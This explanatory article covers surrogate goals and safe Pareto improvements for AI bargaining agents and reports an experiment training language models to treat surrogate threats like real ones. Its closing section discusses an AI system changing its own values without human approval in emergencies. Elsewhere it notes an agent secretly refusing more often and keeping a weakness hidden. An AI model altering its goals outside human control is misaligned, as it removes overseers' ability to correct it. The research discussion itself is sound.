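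An open-minded agent could correct a commitment that it made only because it had never heard of a rival standard of fairness, such as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent some careless commitments. Open-mindedness would not help two agents that had considered every standard and still preferred different ones. Each would have reason to insist on its own standard as long as it thought the other would probably give way.

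## Changing an agent's goals to make threats less harmful

Agents that disagree about what is fair may still end up carrying out threats against each other. One way to limit the damage is to give an agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal added so that others will threaten it instead of something the agent's owner cares about. If the agent refuses to give in and the other side carries out its threat, the owner loses nothing. MacIntosh's defender also changes its preferences, but it does so to make its own threats credible.

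According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea. Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). In his example, Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still hand over money, because she now dreads the sphere, but if she refuses, the worst outcome is that somebody makes it. Baumann thought people would find it hard to change their goals this way and that the idea was more realistic for advanced AI systems.

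### A threat to burn money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives a more ordinary example. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob therefore makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead.

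Suppose the advertising would cost Bob $500, while leaving the market would cost him $300 and be worth $300 to Alice. Bob's agent refuses one time in ten, perhaps because it thinks Alice is bluffing, and Alice always carries out her threat.

| What happens | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in to either threat | $300 | -$300 |
| The agent refuses, and Alice runs the advertising | -$100 | -$500 |
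| The agent refuses, and Alice burns the money | -$100 | $0 |
| Average if Alice threatens to advertise | $260 | -$320 |
| Average if Alice threatens to burn money | $260 | -$270 |

Bob is $50 better off on average if Alice threatens to burn money, and Alice does equally well either way. The surrogate goal only removes the harm from threats that fail, so Bob still loses $300 to extortion nine times out of ten.

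### Changes that leave nobody worse off

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In bargaining, it is often hard to tell whether a proposal is one. An equal split of 100 is better than a breakdown for both sides, but worse for a side that would otherwise have got 80. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for *safe Pareto improvements*, changes that leave every side at least as well off however the original bargaining would have gone, so that nobody has to estimate how likely a breakdown was.

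In the main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints an expert commission to decide whether to demand the desert, and neither country can predict what the commissions will do. If both commissions send armies to claim it, the countries will fight a devastating war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only unarmed leaders, but to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, and the first country's payoff is listed first.

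| | With armies | Unarmed, as the commissions are told to value it | Unarmed, what the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | -5, -5 | -5, -5 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument rests on two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options does not change how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Without the new instructions, going unarmed is always worse, because an armed neighbour could invade, so the commissions would send armies. Under the new instructions, they face a game with the same structure as the armed one, so they will clash unarmed in exactly the cases where they would have gone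 to war.

Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, since otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other's code can enforce such an agreement, as long as each side would have got, without the agreement, at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff.

Bob's surrogate goal works in the same way. His agent now responds to the threat of burning as it would have responded to the threat of advertising. In every case, Alice gets the same payoff as she would have without the surrogate goal, and Bob gets the same or more, however often the agent refuses.

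A vow never to give in does not have this property. If Alice believes the vow, she makes no threat and gets $0 instead of $260. If she doesn't believe it, or has already committed herself, Bob loses $500 instead of $320 on average. Baumann adds that threateners might punish people who make such vows, to discourage others, and would target what those people originally cared about. Oesterheld and Conitzer also warn that the other side may retaliate against a one-sided commitment that leaves it worse off.

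A vow that worked would still be better for Bob than a surrogate goal, since he would lose nothing instead of $270 on average. Even if a surrogate goal improves on what Bob would have done by default, that does not show he should choose it over every alternative. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, credits Oesterheld with pointing this out. Bob could also do both. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that it deflects any punishment for a later vow.

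### What makes a threatener switch targets

The surrogate goal helps only if Alice believes that Bob's agent cares about the burning. If she thinks it is a trick, she will threaten to advertise, and the agent will respond as it would have without the surrogate goal. Bob should announce the change before he makes it, because afterwards the agent has a reason to keep its new weakness secret.

Another difficulty, which Baumann identifies in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), is showing Alice that a surrogate goal is real. People judge what others care about largely by watching what they do, but a good surrogate goal should hardly affect an agent's ordinary behaviour, so that behaviour gives Alice no evidence of the goal. The agent could spend some resources on the goal to convince her, but that would leave Bob with less. It would be better if Alice could inspect the agent's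 goals directly.

The agent also has to respond to both threats the same way. If it gave in to the advertising threat nine times in ten but to the burning threat only half the time, Alice would get $260 on average from the first and $100 from the second, so she would stay with the first.

If the two threats are worth exactly the same to Alice, she has no reason to switch. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate slightly more attractive, for instance by having Bob's agent respond to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertising. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the alternative of making the agent less likely to give in to the original threat. But if Alice ignored the surrogate, perhaps through incompetence, Bob's agent would respond differently to a threat that could really hurt him.

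A small advantage may not be enough if Alice knows something that Bob does not. Suppose a friend at a newspaper would sell her the advertising for $20. Threatening to advertise is then worth $268 to her on average, and she will switch only if the agent gives in to at least 92 per cent of burning threats. Giving in that often would raise Bob's average loss from $270 to $276, still less than $320. But Bob doesn't know who has such a friend, so his agent would have to give in at the same rate to everyone. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models cases in which only the threatener knows how much carrying out each threat would harm her, for example by damaging her reputation.

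Alice might also threaten both targets at once to put more pressure on the agent. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that can grow with the stakes, such as a sphere that becomes more dreadful as it gets larger. Burning money also scales, because Alice can threaten to burn more. The surrogate should also be separate from the original goal. If Alice in the earlier example had chosen "prevent murder" as her surrogate, a single death threat would have targeted both goals.

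### Whether the agent's preferences have to change

Suppose Bob's agent follows CDT and keeps Bob's preferences. When Alice threatens to burn $100, giving in would cost Bob $300 and refusing would cost him nothing, so the agent refuses. Alice can foresee this and threatens to advertise instead. A CDT agent therefore needs the new goal, or some other constraint, before it will give in to the threat to burn money.

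If Bob ignores burning threats, Alice goes back to threatening to advertise, which costs him $320 on average, compared with $270 if he treats both threats alike. An agent that chooses between only these two policies picks the second, and so usually gives up $300 to prevent something it doesn't care about. Baumann makes this point about updateless agents, which can act as if they had the surrogate goal without rewriting themselves. Refusing all threats might be better still, if Alice would respond to that policy by leaving Bob alone.

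Yudkowsky objected that an agent that really had the new goal would want to change its goals again. Once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she has the same reason to guard against threats about spheres as she had to guard against death threats. She might add another surrogate goal, or delete the first so that nobody could use it against her. Baumann answered that she could also make herself care about keeping her new goals, and that an updateless agent would not have this problem.

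Other safe Pareto improvements don't change anyone's preferences. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies *token games*, in which players commit to real actions and payments that depend on symbolic moves they then make, for example by writing them on paper. In one example, two drivers play a version of Chicken and can transfer payoffs to each other.

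| | Real game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | -9, -9 | -6, -9 |
| Only the first dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

Each of the first driver's payoffs moves a fifth of the way towards 6, and the second driver's stay the same. This does not change the structure of the game, so both drivers should make the same choices as before, and neither can end up worse off.

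When the players cannot gain from payments between themselves, they may be able to involve an outsider. Suppose either driver would get 5 for daring alone, so every outcome except a crash totals 6. The drivers agree that if both write "dare", they will really avoid the crash but pay an outsider 24 in total, leaving each of them with -9. If each driver dares one time in six, the right to that payment is worth two thirds on average. The drivers can sell this right in advance and share the price without changing their incentives in the token game.

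Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested all of these methods except the one using outsiders on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Token games with payments or with commitments to destroy some of one's own payoff made improvements possible much more often than changing the representatives' preferences did. But when several improvements were available, bargaining over which to adopt tended to be easier if they worked by changing preferences.

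### When both sides would agree

Even when a change is safe for both sides, one or both may not want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when agents that form expectations about each other would choose such changes for themselves. In the paper's example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different times, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

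DiGiovanni and colleagues give each assistant a program that can renegotiate.

1. The program works out what would happen if both assistants followed their original instructions.
2. If the result would be wasteful, each program proposes something better for both sides.
3. If the proposals match, the assistants carry them out. Otherwise they follow their original instructions.

An assistant might worry that others would bargain harder if they knew it was willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the assistant is certain they will not, meaning that if renegotiation fails, they will treat it exactly as they would have treated its original program. Under this assumption, adding the option to renegotiate never lowers the assistant's expected payoff.

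The assistants might still propose different improvements and be back where they started. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each assistant name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other's program. An assistant can safely include outcomes that give the other assistant no more than it would have got by giving in completely, because these give it no reason to hold out. Assuming also that neither assistant punishes the other for including them, each is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1, which both get from the third slot.

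The guarantee can be weak. If two sides can divide 100 in any way, the lowest payoff for each is 0, so each is guaranteed only 0. This is no improvement if a breakdown leaves both with nothing, but if a breakdown means a war that leaves each side with -100, the guarantee raises both to 0.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda lists several weaknesses in this result. The result assumes that both sides commit without seeing what the other has done, and that each can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to different programs. The Center also thinks the published method needs reworking because it offers a fallback even to opponents that renegotiate aggressively, which leaves them with little to lose.

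Making failed bargaining less harmful can also encourage tougher bargaining. Once Alice has switched to burning money, Bob loses nothing when his agent refuses. If he secretly made it refuse half the time, his average loss would fall from $270 to $150, and Alice's gain would fall from $260 to $100. If she had foreseen this, she would not have switched.

The Center is considering two rules that might reassure the other side. One requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part in the arrangement. The stricter rule requires the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60 per cent whoever it meets follows the first rule, but it breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it not expected a breakdown in bargaining to be safe. Researchers have not settled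 whether the stricter rule is necessary. If it is, an agent may need its surrogate goal before it decides how hard to bargain, so that it still has something to lose when it decides.

### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money to bake pineapple pizzas.

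In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, so treating both kinds of threat alike was trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore threats that would not hurt the user and to give in to highly effective ones. They then compared four methods of adding the surrogate goal.

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
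- **Three separate steps** had the model detect a burning threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The model took the last step without seeing the original threat or any mention of surrogate goals.
- **Fine-tuning**, or further training on examples, taught the model to answer burning threats as it would have answered the ordinary ones.
- **Three steps with a fine-tuned translator** used further training only for the translation.

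The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario. They compared how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change with how often it gave in to the burning threat afterwards. They squared the difference, averaged it over the scenarios and corrected for random variation in the samples. A model that gave in to 60 per cent of ordinary threats and 50 per cent of burning threats would score 0.01. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

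To see whether the surrogate goal affected other decisions, they also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some mentioned a bush fire "threatening" a house with money inside.

| Method | How well responses to the two threats matched | Average change in decisions without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answering at once | Poorly | More than 10 points |
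| Simple prompt, reasoning first | Poorly | Slightly more than 5 points |
| Three steps | Almost as well as fine-tuning | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |

The figures in the last column are rough conversions from squared differences. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and generally did not make models more likely to give in to pointless ones. They had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's scores. Training a model on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

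The three-step method gave results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios because GPT-3.5 refused to translate many of the threats. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, training it on 69 scenarios and testing it on the other 32. The results therefore show that the idea is feasible, but they don't show how current models behave.

The experiment tested only whether an agent could respond to both threats in the same way. No threatener had to decide whether to believe that the agent had the surrogate goal, or whether to threaten that goal instead. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer negative advertising with positive advertising. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

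### More threats, side effects and control over goals

A surrogate goal could attract people who would not otherwise have made a threat, since making a platinum sphere, unlike a death threat, is legal. Switching targets lowers Bob's average loss per threat from $320 to $270, so he would lose more in total if the number of threats rose by more than about 19 per cent. Baumann recommends a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten along with the original goal. This is difficult to arrange because conditions change. For instance, better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap.

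Surrogate goals may also work less well when several people care about the same thing. If Alice's relatives, who also want her to live, each chose a different surrogate, an extortionist might still prefer a death threat because it would pressure the whole family at once.

An agent may also pursue its surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that an agent might waste resources campaigning against art installations that burn banknotes. For his surrogate goal, Baumann chose platinum spheres of an exact size because they hardly ever occur naturally. He also suggested a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat, but the agent would then have to reliably distinguish threats from offers of trade, which is hard.

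Such a trigger would matter even more in a bolder version of the idea, in which the agent dreads something its owner would welcome. If Bob's agent dreaded donations to his favourite charity, Alice might threaten to make one, and Bob would be pleased if she carried out the threat. But without the trigger, the agent would try to prevent all such donations. Baumann thought the bolder version particularly fragile.

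Bob may not want anyone to alter his agent's goals. AI developers have good reason to forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that such a rule could prevent a system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach a human, so it proposes an exception for such cases. But the system would have to judge for itself whether a change qualified, when nobody could correct it.

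The Center also points out that an agent does not need to change its preferences broadly, as long as it gives in to surrogate threats as often as to equally credible ordinary ones. The three-step method does roughly this by using a separate program to translate the threat before the model sees it, so the model can respond with the goals it already had. Bob keeps control of his agent's goals, but he could remove the program once Alice had switched to burning money, so she would need some assurance that it would stay in place.
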